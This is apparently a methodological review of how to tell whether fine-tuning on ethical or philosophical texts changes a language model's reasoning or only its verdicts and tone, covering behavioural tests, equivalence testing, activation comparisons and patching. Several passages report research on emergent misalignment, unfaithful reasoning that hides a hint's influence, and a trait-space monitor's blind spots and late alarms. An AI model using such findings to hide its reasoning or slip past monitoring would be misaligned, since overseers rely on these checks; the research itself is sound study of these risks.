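| Heliocentric | 21.4 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Geocentric, among premodern answers | 24.3 | 22.7 | 23.5 |
| Heliocentric, among premodern answers | 12.7 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Heliocentric, among modern answers | 68.7 | 71.0 | 66.7 |

(De Bernardis also gives 35.2 per cent for the base model's premodern share, but his figures for the four types of prompt average 30.9.)

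Geocentric answers rose by 7.7 points after 1,000 steps. Essentially all of that rise, by Kitagawa's formula, comes from the model using the premodern frame more often. Within that frame, it was about as likely to give a geocentric answer as before. This is the pattern of Model A, and De Bernardis concludes that fine-tuning mainly changed which frame the model used, while its stance within each frame stayed comparatively stable.

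That conclusion holds for geocentric answers but not for heliocentric ones. Among premodern answers, the heliocentric share fell from 12.7 to 2.2 per cent, mostly because more premodern answers took no clear stance. This drop accounts for about 5 of the 19 percentage points by which the heliocentric share fell overall.

Premodern explanations usually rely on an Earth-centred universe, so the frame and stance labels partly overlap, but they are distinct. In one continuation, the fine-tuned model used period prose to explain the Sun's yearly path by the Earth's motion, and the judge labelled it both premodern and heliocentric. De Bernardis also repeated the labelling with stricter definitions, under which archaic wording alone didn't count as a premodern frame. Under these definitions, the premodern share rose from about 23 per cent before training to 56 per cent after, while the geocentric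 share of premodern answers went from 32 to 33 per cent. The result is therefore unlikely to be only a change of register.

A change in the mix of prompts doesn't seem to explain the stability either. Dividing the geocentric rate by the premodern rate for each type of prompt gives a rough check. The ratio went from 35 to 31 per cent for astronomy prompts, from 34 to 27 per cent for declarative ones and from 15 to 16 per cent for questions. General prompts, the fourth type, produced too few premodern answers to compare.

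An earlier part of the experiment used a much smaller model, with 110 million parameters, which De Bernardis trained from scratch on books without astronomy. Further training on the old astronomy raised its ambiguous answers from 41 to 55 per cent and its use of hedging phrases such as "it would seem" from 12 to 20 per cent. Geocentric answers fell from 3.3 to 1.9 per cent. The small model seems to have learned the scholars' caution but not their cosmology, though about 94 per cent of its output was only partly coherent.

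The larger model's results call for caution. De Bernardis trained it once at each length and had no comparison model, such as one trained on old texts about other subjects. All the prompts were in a scholastic style, which invites premodern answers, and he reports no human check of the judge's labels. His significance tests treat the 560 pairs of answers as independent, although they come from only 112 prompts. Changes from a modern to a premodern frame outnumbered the reverse by 141 to 9, so that shift would almost certainly survive a test that accounted for the shared prompts. Changes from heliocentric to geocentric outnumbered the reverse by only 19 to 2, so that shift is less certain to survive.

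De Bernardis also suggests that the model first chooses a frame, which then limits its stance. In *can a language model discover heliocentrism*, his account for general readers, he writes that the medieval way of speaking seemed to come first and the lean towards geocentrism afterwards. The measurements don't show that order, since both changes were already nearly complete after 500 steps. The labels describe finished texts, so they can't show whether the frame led to the stance.

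### Reasons that come after the verdict

The same doubt applies to any split based on stated reasons. Suppose the base model in the lying example settles on a verdict first and then adds a reason that suits it, citing duty in 70 per cent of its refusals and 20 per cent of its other answers. This would produce the base model's row in the first table. If fine-tuning raises refusals from 40 to 60 per cent without changing how the model picks reasons, the share of answers that cite duty rises from 40 to 50 per cent. The refusal rate becomes 84 per cent among answers that cite duty and 36 per cent among those that cite outcomes. Kitagawa's formula would attribute about 5 of the 20 points to the increase in duty rationales, even though the rationales had no influence on any verdict.

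There is some evidence that a model's stated moral reasons can fail to match its choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* reports such mismatches in some of its 13 models. It proposes a sharper test that uses pairs of dilemmas in which the answer that sounds most high-minded conflicts with the correct action.

The position of the verdict in the text gives a clue to whether it follows from the reasons. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* detects early commitment by having a judging model ignore any opening summary of the story, divide the remaining analysis into thirds and check whether the verdict appears in the first. If early commitment became more common after fine-tuning, the longer justifications that followed would deserve less trust. But even a verdict that comes last may have been predictable from the start, so the researcher has to intervene on the reasoning itself.

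### Exchanging the models' reasoning

One intervention is to give each model the other's written reasoning, with the verdict removed, and ask for a decision. Here are two invented sets of results:

| Who writes the reasoning | Who gives the verdict | Refusals if verdicts follow the reasoning (%) | Refusals if verdicts follow the model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 40 | 40 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | 57 | 43 |
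| Base | Fine-tuned | 43 | 57 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | 60 | 60 |

In the first set, swapping the reasoning changes the refusal rate by 17 points, while swapping the model changes it by 3. In the second set, these effects are reversed, which would suggest that the fine-tuned model's refusals depend on something missing from its written reasoning.

*Thought Branches* (2025) describes a similar procedure for factual questions. The researchers gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 points, and for each picked one chain of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then added the opening sentences of that reasoning to a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 answers. If the hinted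 answer remains common, the reasoning must be carrying the hint's influence. Repeating this with more and more sentences shows where the influence enters. For moral cases, a researcher could replace the hint with fine-tuning and move reasoning between the original and fine-tuned models.

The verdict should be removed completely from the reasons before a second model reads them. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) reports on giving one model's reasoning about competition mathematics problems to another. When the second model had to answer immediately, it was usually correct only after the borrowed text contained the answer. When it could reason further first, it was often correct before that point. Whether the second model can reason further also matters for moral cases, because an immediate verdict reflects the borrowed reasons more directly, while further reasoning lets the model add its own.

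Even a clean exchange has limits. The base model may respond oddly to prose in the style of a sermon, so the researcher should repeat the exchange with the reasoning rewritten in plain prose. A positive result also shows that these reasons can change a verdict, but the model might have reached the same verdict without writing any. Comparing answers with and without written reasoning helps with that question. (Activation patching, covered in "Looking for a common change inside the model", makes a similar exchange between the models' internal computations.)

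*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) includes a careful version of the with-and-without comparison, using scenarios that give models an incentive to act against their own moral judgment. Asking two models, Llama-3.1 and OLMo-3, to think about what was at stake before acting moved their choices back towards that judgment more than a non-moral task of the same length did, so the benefit didn't come only from writing more text. On OLMo-3, naming the moral norm produced about a third of the effect, though the interval runs from 18 to 64 per cent. Moral reasoning also reduced violations by a similar proportion when the researchers removed the incentive, which suggests a general effect on behaviour more than a specific defence against pressure.

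### When the reasoning is in another language

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) changed the language of the reasoning while keeping the case the same. The cases were 847 conflicts collected from the Reddit forum mentioned earlier and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese dataset. Nine models gave a verdict on whether the narrator of each had behaved badly. They did this in four conditions, with the story in English or Chinese and the reasoning in English or Chinese.

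On the Reddit cases, changing the language of the reasoning moved a model's share of guilty verdicts by an average of 7.2 percentage points, while changing the language of the story moved it by 3.5. The figures for the Chinese cases were almost the same, at 6.9 and 3.3. For most models on the Reddit cases, the two changes flipped similar numbers of individual verdicts, so the flips caused by the reasoning language must have been more one-sided. They mostly made the models more lenient when reasoning in Chinese.

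When Li and colleagues kept the story's language fixed, 19.3 per cent of verdicts differed between English and Chinese reasoning. In the quarter of cases where the English and Chinese reasoning was most similar, only 2.9 per cent did. This fits the idea that verdicts depend on what the reasoning says. But clear-cut cases probably produce both similar reasoning and stable verdicts, so some of the association would exist even if the reasoning didn't affect the verdicts. Some verdicts also flipped when the reasoning was very similar, so the written reasons can't be the whole explanation.

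The instruction also told the model to act as a native speaker who thought only in that language, and the Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long. Telling models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the effect without removing it. Some models kept reasoning in Chinese when told to use English, although the reasoning language still had the larger effect among those that complied. Li and colleagues describe their evidence as behavioural and make no claim about internal computation. The experiment shows that changing how a model writes its reasons can affect its verdicts, but it doesn't separate the effect of the reasons from that of everything else the instruction changed.

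### Varying the features of a case

A stated reason also makes a prediction about other cases. If a model says Nadia may speak because Tom had no right to ask for her promise, its verdict should change when Tom does have that right, and should stay the same when an irrelevant detail changes. A factorial design tests this by writing a case in every combination of the features of interest. The researcher then estimates how much weight each model's verdicts put on each feature:

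log-odds of breaking the promise = b₀ + b₁ × harm + b₂ × right + b₃ × harm × right

Harm is 1 if serious harm is at stake and 0 otherwise, and right is 1 if the person had a right to ask for the promise and 0 otherwise. The intercept b₀ measures a general readiness to break promises, b₁ and b₂ are the weights on the two features, and b₃ lets the effect of each depend on the other. In the table of Nadia's promises, fine-tuning changed the effect of harm from +60 points to 0 and the effect of the right to ask from 0 to −60. If the fine-tuned model's rationales also started to mention that right, its reasons and verdicts would have changed together, as the claim about style predicts. If only b₀ had changed, the change would be a verdict bias, whatever the rationales mentioned.

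Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, varied three features in 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. One variation spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker. In one dilemma, killing a gang leader is the only way to save some hostages, and the third variation changes the hostages to "your family". They asked 22 models about each version 60 times, using three forms of the question and both orders of the options. Most shifts were 5 to 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule.

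Similar verdicts on the original dilemmas often came with different weights on the factors that were varied. On average, the models responded most to explicit benefits, but in a survey of 132 people, explicit benefits raised willingness to break the rule the least (8.3 points) and closeness to the victims raised it the most (12.2). GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65 per cent of the original dilemmas, and OpenHermes, an older model, on only 35 per cent. But for two of the three variations, OpenHermes's shifts across dilemmas matched people's more closely than GPT-4o-mini's did.

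The design changes one feature at a time, so it can't estimate interactions such as b₃. It also has no morally irrelevant edits for comparison, so although random noise wouldn't push so many models in the same direction, added detail of any kind might. Because Sauter and Schirmer turned the models' reasoning off, the weights describe verdicts and not stated reasons.

Li and colleagues estimated weights from existing stories by having five models score each story on moral considerations such as care, equality and loyalty, then using a regression to relate the scores to the verdicts. Between languages, the intercept shifted but the ranking of the weights stayed similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. They conclude that the models apply the same priorities more leniently in Chinese, which would be closer to Model B than to Model A. However, a ranking of seven weights can stay the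 same while their sizes change a lot, and the stories differ in many ways besides the scored features. Li and colleagues also say, based on a qualitative reading of examples, that the reasoning language activates different moral frameworks.

The most direct test of whether fine-tuning can install chosen weights comes from Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They trained two versions of GPT-4o, each on 400 synthetic examples of a game in which two players cooperate or defect in turn. Every example had different payoffs, and every answer worked through the calculation to the best choice. In one set, the best choice maximised the player's own payoff. In the other, it gave equal weight to the player's own payoff and to a Kantian consideration, the payoff the player would get if both players acted the same way. The researchers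 then estimated three weights from choices in this game and two others:

| Weight | GPT-4o | Trained on self-interest | Trained on Kantian preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of getting less than the other player | 0.04 | −0.03 (target 0) | −0.01 (target 0) |
| Dislike of getting more than the other player | 0.61 | 0.22 (target 0) | 0.44 (target 0) |
| Kantian consideration | 0.05 | 0.17 (target 0) | 0.41 (target 0.5) |

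The Kantian model's weights moved in the intended directions, but it kept much of the base model's tendency to avoid getting more than the other player. The self-interested model moved away from its target on the Kantian weight, although Lu and colleagues suggest that their data may not be enough to estimate that weight well.

The model's choices also didn't follow from the calculation it had been trained to write. It cooperated whenever it moved first, in every version of the game. In one version, it did so even though its stated beliefs about the other player implied an expected payoff of about 50 points for defecting and 27.5 for cooperating. Lu and colleagues suspect that too many training examples had cooperation as the right first move. If so, the model learned a common answer instead of the rule behind it. The tests required short answers in a fixed format, so they can't show whether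 writing out the calculation would have corrected the choice.

Answers to unrelated cases were another sign that the weights had changed. All three models always answered that a self-driving car should sacrifice its one passenger to save ten pedestrians. But they differed greatly in how much family mattered when they were asked about buying a car programmed to save the most lives. The self-interested model's average willingness to buy was 87.5 out of 100 with a coworker on board and 20 with a family member. The averages were 67 and 66 for the Kantian model, and 71 and 66 for the original GPT-4o. Self-interest only partly explains this difference, because the self-interested model expressed no interest in buying a car that protected its passengers and family either. Lu and colleagues also report only one trained model of each kind.

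### Showing that something stayed the same

To claim that fine-tuning changed only a model's decisions is to claim that its verdicts changed and its reasons didn't. A non-significant test can't establish that the reasons didn't change. The claim that only the reasons changed has the same problem, because it requires showing that the verdicts didn't change.

To support a claim of no difference, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest change that would be too small to matter, such as 5 percentage points. The researcher then uses the two one-sided tests procedure to try to reject two null hypotheses, that the true change is −5 or lower and that it is +5 or higher. If both are rejected at the 0.05 level, the researcher concludes that the change lies within the margin. This is equivalent to checking that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between −5 and +5. The interval is 90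 per cent, not 95, because each test allows a 5 per cent error on its own side.

Suppose refusals rose by 1 point, with a 90 per cent interval from −4 to +6. Because the interval extends past +5, the data don't show that verdicts stayed the same within a margin of 5 points in either direction. Many papers would still report that they did, because an ordinary test of whether the change is zero gives a p-value of about 0.74. The standard error is about 3.0 points, so the p-value is 0.02 against a fall of 5 points or more and 0.09 against a rise of 5 points or more. At the 5 per cent level, the data rule out such a fall but not such a rise. With about 60 per cent more independent cases and the same average change, the interval would shrink to about −3 to +5 and just fit within the margin.

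A change can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. If the margin is 5 points, an interval from +1 to +4 excludes zero but lies within the margin. Because the result depends heavily on the margin, the researcher has to choose it before seeing the data. If models trained on neutral text with different random seeds typically differ by 4 points, one training run can't show that the training texts generally cause a change of less than 2 points.

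Sauter and Schirmer say that a model's sensitivity to context is independent of how strictly it follows rules in the original dilemmas, which is a claim of no difference. They regressed the 22 models' scores on the altered dilemmas against their scores on the originals, and each 95 per cent interval for the slope included 1. But an interval that includes 1 is good evidence that the slope is close to 1 only if it is narrow, such as 0.95 to 1.05 rather than 0.5 to 1.5.

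De Bernardis's finding that stance stayed stable has the same weakness. The geocentric share of premodern answers went from 24.3 to 23.5 per cent, and he gives no interval for the difference. If the answers are treated as independent, a rough 90 per cent interval is −7 to +6 points, and allowing for the repeated prompts would probably widen it. That interval rules out a doubling of the share, but it extends beyond 5 points in both directions, so it doesn't show that the share stayed the same to within that margin.

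Verdicts on individual cases can change even when the average rate stays equivalent, because rises on some cases can cancel falls on others. A researcher who claims that only the reasons changed should therefore apply the equivalence margin to each type of case, or to the weight of each factor in a factorial design, as well as to the overall rate.

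## Looking for a common change inside the model

The tests so far use only what the models write. A researcher who can run both models on their own machines can also compare their activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. If fine-tuning has taught a model to reason in one way about everything, part of the change in activations may be the same for any text.

### Comparing activations on identical text

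A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which each layer updates in turn. Gemma 2 9B, for example, has 42 layers and uses 3,584 numbers per token, so each list is a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions. Subtracting the base model's list from the fine-tuned model's gives an arrow that shows how far and in which direction fine-tuning moved the point.

Both models have to read identical text. If each model read its own answers, the one trained on sermons would read "ought" and "thou" while the base model read plain prose, and their activations would differ for that reason alone. The texts can include answers from both models, as long as both models read all of them. The researcher then records the activations at the same layer and token in each model.

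Let δᵢ be the arrow for text i. The shared part of the change is:

shared part = |mean of δ|² / mean of |δ|²

The bars stand for length, and an arrow's squared length is the sum of the squares of its numbers. The shared part is 1 if fine-tuning moved the activations by the same arrow on every text, and 0 if the arrows cancel out. Here are some invented arrows in two dimensions:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Mean | Shared part |
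|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common push | (4, 3) | (4, −3) | (4, 1) | (4, −1) | (4, 0) | 0.76 |
| Opposite pushes | (4, 3) | (−4, −3) | (4, 1) | (−4, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| One text changed | (8, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.25 |

In the first row, the squared lengths are 25, 25, 17 and 17, which average 21. The mean arrow has a squared length of 16, so the shared part is 16/21, or 0.76. In the last row, fine-tuning had an effect on only one text, but the shared part is still 0.25. Unrelated arrows give about 1/n on average, where n is the number of texts. With few texts, it's better to report (n × shared part − 1)/(n − 1), which turns 0.25 into 0 and 0.76 into 0.68.

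The same formula works for a single score. For the 12 duty scores in "Testing whether the change runs the same way across cases", the shared part is 0.58, or 0.93 without case 12.

A low value doesn't rule out a reasoning style. Suppose texts 1 and 3 in the second row contain a valid promise and texts 2 and 4 an invalid one. A model that had learned to treat valid and invalid promises differently might show exactly these arrows while applying one rule throughout. The researcher should therefore also calculate the shared part within each type of case.

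A high value doesn't establish a style either, because fine-tuning on almost anything may push all activations the same way, for example towards a new answer format. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that some behavioural measures, such as the rate of invented facts, rose after any fine-tuning, so the researchers subtracted the scores of a model trained on harmless code. Kaplan's internal measurements in the drift study also changed after training on correct medical advice. To correct for such general effects, a researcher can subtract a comparison model's arrow from the fine-tuned model's arrow on each text and calculate the shared part of what remains.

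Like the test cases, the texts should include some from outside the training domain. Otherwise, a large shared part may show only how the model now processes the subjects it was trained on.

### Traces of the training subject

A common change can reflect the subject of the training texts, even when it is measured on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, such as wrong instructions for baking cakes, from invented documents. Others had learned to give harmful advice, to hide a word in a guessing game or to express a love of cats.

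The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens. Five tokens contain little information about a text's subject, so the averages mostly reflect what the fine-tuned model does regardless of subject.

The researchers then steered the models by adding these averages to their activations while they wrote. The steered models wrote text that resembled their training data, even in reply to unrelated requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks, and one trained on the baking documents started to describe how to bake cakes.

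They also built an agent from GPT-5 to work out what each model had learned. When it had the activation results and could ask the models up to five questions, the agent identified the broad aim of the training for 91 per cent of the models. Without the activation results, it did so for only 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. It was less accurate on the details, where it earned at least 4 points out of 5 for 30 per cent of the models when it had the activation results and 1 per cent when it didn't.

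Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better by making cake-related text more likely in every context. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference with the corresponding part from the base model. All three models became worse at predicting the training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. This supports the explanation, although the third model had changed so much that replacing its activations in any direction tended to do damage.

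Mixing ordinary web text into the training data weakened the traces, but it also tended to make the models learn the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model. With equal amounts of web text and the original training data, the agent no longer scored above 2 out of 5 on average. Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace.

A set of 5,000 sermon-style answers to dilemmas is narrow in much the same way as the baking documents. A large change shared across news reports and recipes might therefore show only that the sermon model tends to talk about morality whatever the subject. A useful comparison would be a model trained on the same dilemmas, in the same style, but with every verdict defended by its outcomes. Training should leave much the same trace of subject and style in both models, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the kind of reasoning.

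### One axis for benign and dangerous training

Models that have learned quite different things can also share a direction. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2026) tracked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters while fine-tuning them, to detect emergent misalignment as it developed.

They first found a direction for each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait, they asked the original model 30 questions under five instructions that encouraged the trait and five that discouraged it. The direction is the difference between the average activations in the two conditions. During fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the activations and measured how far the average had moved along each direction, which reduced the internal change to seven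 numbers.

Principal component analysis finds the axis along which a set of points varies most. The researchers applied it to the final results of 48 training runs that trained models on insecure code, bad medical advice, answers from a model told to obey every instruction, or ordinary school maths. The main axis accounted for 65.5 per cent of the variance in the first version of the paper and about 78 per cent in a later one. Models further along this axis were less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking.

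Maths training also moved the models along this axis. In Llama and Gemma, the direction was nearly the same for maths as for bad medical advice, and only the distance differed. In Mistral and Qwen, the direction also differed somewhat. So a direction shared by many training runs need not represent anything specific to what one of them taught.

Nghiem and colleagues found the same pattern in a better-controlled experiment. They trained models on either dangerous or safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Models trained on the dangerous answers gave misaligned replies to between 7.4 and 26.4 per cent of unrelated questions, depending on the model, compared with less than 0.5 per cent for those trained on the safe answers. Yet both kinds of training moved the models along the main axis. In Llama, training on the safe answers produced 72 per cent as much internal movement as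 training on the dangerous ones.

Some of the distinguishing information was in the other dimensions. The researchers missed 18.9 per cent of the dangerous stages of training when they used the main axis alone, but only 1.8 per cent when they used all seven numbers. A researcher looking for a reasoning style should therefore examine what is left after removing the most common direction, since the style may well be there.

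The 65.5 per cent figure measures how alike the training runs were after averaging over all the prompts. Unlike the shared part defined above, it can't show whether a single model changed in the same way on every prompt. Some of the concentration on one axis probably arose because the directions for the desirable traits overlapped. Measuring only seven directions can also miss a great deal. In a larger Qwen model, the seven together captured only 0.34 per cent of a misalignment direction found in earlier work, about as much as chance would produce.

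### Splitting activations into features

An arrow with thousands of numbers is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder tries to make it readable by rebuilding each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, called features. If h is the activation, the calculation is:

z = ReLU(W₁(h − b) + c)

rebuilt h = W₂z + b

The list z gives the strength of each feature, and ReLU sets negative strengths to zero. The columns of W₂ are the features' directions, and b and c are constants learned in training. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. The penalty keeps most strengths at zero. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts on which it is strongest. They might name a feature "promise" because it is strong in passages about promises, though it could be responding to legal vocabulary.

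Autoencoders trained on a base model may describe a fine-tuned one badly. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on general instructions, then fed the differences between the two models' activations to a public set of autoencoders trained on the base model. The error was 1.13 to 2.46 times the size of the difference, worse than always predicting zero. New autoencoders trained on the differences had errors of 0.34 to 0.65. However, the public autoencoders were trained to rebuild whole activations, so the differences were unlike their training data. A fairer test would have them rebuild each model's activations and then subtract one result from the other.

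Prasanth K concludes that the fine-tuning produced features largely unlike the base model's. On average, a new feature's closest match among the 16,384 old ones had a cosine similarity of 0.07, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. But a random direction in 3,584 dimensions would also have a closest match of about 0.07 among 16,384 random others. The result could mean that the features are new, or that many entries in the new dictionaries are noise. Training each dictionary again with another random seed and keeping only the features that reappear would help show which.

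A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for two models. It uses one list of feature strengths for both, but gives each feature two directions, one for rebuilding the base model's activations and one for rebuilding the fine-tuned model's. If a feature's base direction has almost no length, the feature seems to exist only in the fine-tuned model.

A feature can look new because of the penalty, which usually depends on the lengths of the feature's directions in both models. Suppose a feature for obligations matters a little in the base model and a lot in the fine-tuned one. Shrinking the base direction to zero may reduce the penalty by more than it increases the error, making the feature look new. A crosscoder can also represent one idea with a single feature in one model and several different features in the other. Minder and colleagues mention earlier work that identified such methodological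 problems and proposed improvements. A simple check is to measure how much worse the base model's rebuilt activations become without the supposedly new feature.

### A model trained on Marcus Aurelius

The closest work to a study of philosophical reasoning style is a series of newsletter articles, not peer reviewed, about a 28-layer model fine-tuned with LoRA on Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic. In *The Pattern Holds*, Blackwell reports that fine-tuning created few new features. At layer 22, only 15 of the 286 active features appeared in the fine-tuned model alone, and 13 of those had a negligible effect when Blackwell switched them individually. At layer 16, six features appeared in the fine-tuned model alone, and four of them had a measurable effect.

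Fine-tuning seemed mostly to change how strongly the model used features it already had. Blackwell sorted the 211 features shared by both models at layer 16 into five groups by which passages activated them. One group was most active in passages about death and impermanence, and another in passages about practical ethics. The first group's largest effect on any passage was 1.449 on Blackwell's scale, about seven times the effect of the strongest new feature.

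The comparison is less impressive than it sounds because the group contains 81 features. Its largest effect is about 0.018 per feature, compared with 0.207 for the strongest new feature. To show that grouping matters, Blackwell would need to compare each group with random sets of 81 shared features. The groups are also poorly separated, scoring 0.098 on a measure of separation with a maximum of 1, and the sorting method would have produced five groups from any data.

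The dictionaries are another weak point. Blackwell's had 6.5 times as many features as training examples, so an autoencoder could have nearly memorised the examples. But on text it hadn't seen, the autoencoder trained on the fine-tuned model rebuilt that model's activations about five times as well as the one trained on the base model, which is some evidence against pure memorisation.

A second test, on advertising copy in 12 styles, suggests that the method is sensitive to register. The shared features grouped the styles by tone and sentence form, with warm, narrative copy grouped together, for example. Advertisements for technology start-ups and for children's products fell into one group, which Blackwell attributes to their short declarative sentences. Since form affected the results for advertising this much, it probably also affects the results for a Roman emperor's writing in translation.

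Blackwell's planned next test uses a different author from the same philosophical tradition. This would help, but another Stoic in an old-fashioned translation would share much of the register. Comparing an archaic translation of Marcus Aurelius with a modern commentary that makes the same arguments in plain prose would be more informative. Features that respond to both are better candidates for Stoic reasoning than features that respond only to the translation. Adding an archaic text on another subject, such as farming, would help identify features that respond to old-fashioned prose in general.

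### Patching

The measurements above show that activations changed, but not that the change affected any answer. Patching tests this by copying activations from one model into another while it processes the same text. If copying the base model's activations into the fine-tuned model restores the old answer, the replaced activations were necessary for the new one. If copying the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model produces the new answer, the copied activations were sufficient to produce it.

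*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* applied patching to the Knobe effect. The fine-tuning here was general chat training. The figures show how much more intentional the models rated harmful side effects than helpful ones, on average, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Model | Base | Fine-tuned | Lowest gap after patching one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
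| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

The patch doesn't really show that the effect is located in a small set of middle and late layers, as the researchers conclude. Replacing the fine-tuned model's activations at layer 15 with the base model's creates a hybrid that is the base model up to layer 15 and the fine-tuned model after it. The gap may therefore disappear because the patch has removed changes from many layers.

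The patched model's other scores support this reading. On a broad test of knowledge, Mistral scored 59.5 per cent before fine-tuning and 53.4 per cent after it, while the patched model scored 59.3 per cent. On a test of truthfulness, Mistral scored 42.6 per cent before and 55.9 per cent after, while the patched model scored 46.1 per cent. The patch seems to have undone much of the fine-tuning along with the Knobe effect. The table also gives the lowest gap across all the layers, and the lowest of dozens of results will tend to look good.

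A more selective patch replaces only the part of the activation along one direction, as Minder and colleagues did with their average differences. For a control direction, they used the difference between the base model's activations at two random tokens of chat text, which is more likely to affect the model's later calculations than a random direction is. A random direction may have almost no effect on those calculations, which would make any real direction look important by comparison.

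### Moral framing and ethical theories

Fine-tuning can also change how a model uses information it already had. In *Decoded but Unused*, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz studied how describing the same event in a different moral frame affects a model's judgement. The framing was already readable from the pretrained model's activations, but it had a causal effect on the judgement only after instruction tuning. The alignment between the representations of the framing and the judgement was 8.4 times as large in the tuned model as at the same layer of the pretrained model.

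Fine-tuning may make a model follow a different rule without giving it new features, and a study of reasoning style could easily miss this. For example, the base model may already represent whether Tom had a right to ask for Nadia's promise but not use that information in its verdict. If fine-tuning makes the verdict depend on it, a search for new features could find nothing. Patching the representation in both models would reveal the difference, because it would change the verdict only in the fine-tuned one.

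Researchers could also look for a direction that stands for Kantian reasoning and check whether training on Kant moved the model along it, but such movement may only reflect a change in what the model approves of. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* studied six moral systems, including deontology, in 13 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each system had its own direction, but all the directions lay in a small shared space associated with approval. Moving a model along one direction also had some of the same effect on its judgements as moving it along another.

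This shared space already existed in the pretrained models. Supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) reshaped it more than later training on preferences did. A researcher comparing two stages of training shouldn't assume that either created the directions.

Steering experiments show how hard it is to tell a change of label from a change of reasoning. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) steered three chat models between utilitarian and deontological answers to 495 everyday dilemmas, without fine-tuning them. In a Llama 2 model, the probability of naming utilitarianism rather than deontology was 62 per cent by default, 84 per cent after blocking deontological pathways and 20 per cent after blocking utilitarian ones. In Vicuna, another of the models, blocking deontological pathways instead lowered that probability from 81 to 61 per cent, although a refined version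 of the method gave better control.

Yuan and colleagues scored these answers by which theory the model named. They also chose some of the internal units to block by how closely those units matched the model's output for the theory's name, so blocking them very likely affected the names. They report a human evaluation that supports the method, but scoring the rationales with the names removed would test more directly whether the models reasoned differently.

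### Combining internal and behavioural tests

Internal evidence is most useful for finding out whether a single change causes similar answers to different cases. Suppose the sermon model gives more weight to obligations in cases about promises, hospital beds and noisy flats. This could result from one change or three separate ones. The researcher can subtract the changes found in comparison models, look for a direction using only the promise cases, and then remove that direction while the model answers the other cases. If the duty scores for hospital beds and noisy flats fall back towards the base model's, the same internal change contributes to the model's reasons in all three domains.

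The researcher should also check the model's outputs to see what else changes when the direction is removed, since the activations alone don't show this. If the model writes in a modern style but its rationale scores stay the same, the direction encodes writing style. If the model stops bringing up morality in recipes, the direction probably encodes some of the training data's subject matter. If every answer becomes incoherent, the test provides little evidence about reasoning.

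Internal measurements can also reveal changes that don't appear in the verdicts. The two models' activations can differ even on a case where both always answer no. Testing whether that difference affects anything the model would write requires harder cases or longer answers.

Such tools depend heavily on behavioural data, as Nghiem and colleagues' detector shows. To build it, they had to score the models' answers at hundreds of training checkpoints. When they applied one version to a larger Qwen model without new behavioural data, it missed every dangerous checkpoint. After they recalibrated it on that model's answers, it missed 16.4 per cent of them. The detector also gave little advance warning. In 24 dangerous training runs, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the danger threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four.

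Repeated training is just as necessary when studying activations. If a direction found in one model trained on sermons has no effect on the rationales of a second model, trained on the same sermons with a different seed, the direction is specific to the first model rather than a general effect of training on sermons.

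## What experiments with philosophical and ethical texts have shown

Researchers have fine-tuned language models on religious texts, Stoic letters, dilemmas from novels and answers revised to fit an ethical theory. In several of these experiments, the model's answers changed on subjects far from the training texts. But few of the researchers scored the model's reasons separately from both its verdicts and its tone, so the evidence that fine-tuning changes reasoning style is much weaker than the evidence that it broadly changes verdicts or tone.

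### What 17 prompts can show

*Six Llamas* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on five religious corpora to find out whether the corpora lead to different patterns of ethical reasoning. Each model answers the same 17 prompts at several temperatures.

Seventeen prompts are enough to establish a direction of change if the rationales on nearly all of them move the same way. If the rationales on all 17 moved towards obligations, the lower bound on the share of similar cases that would do so is 84 per cent. If 13 moved that way and four the other way, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.049, and the 95 per cent interval for the share is 50 to 93 per cent.

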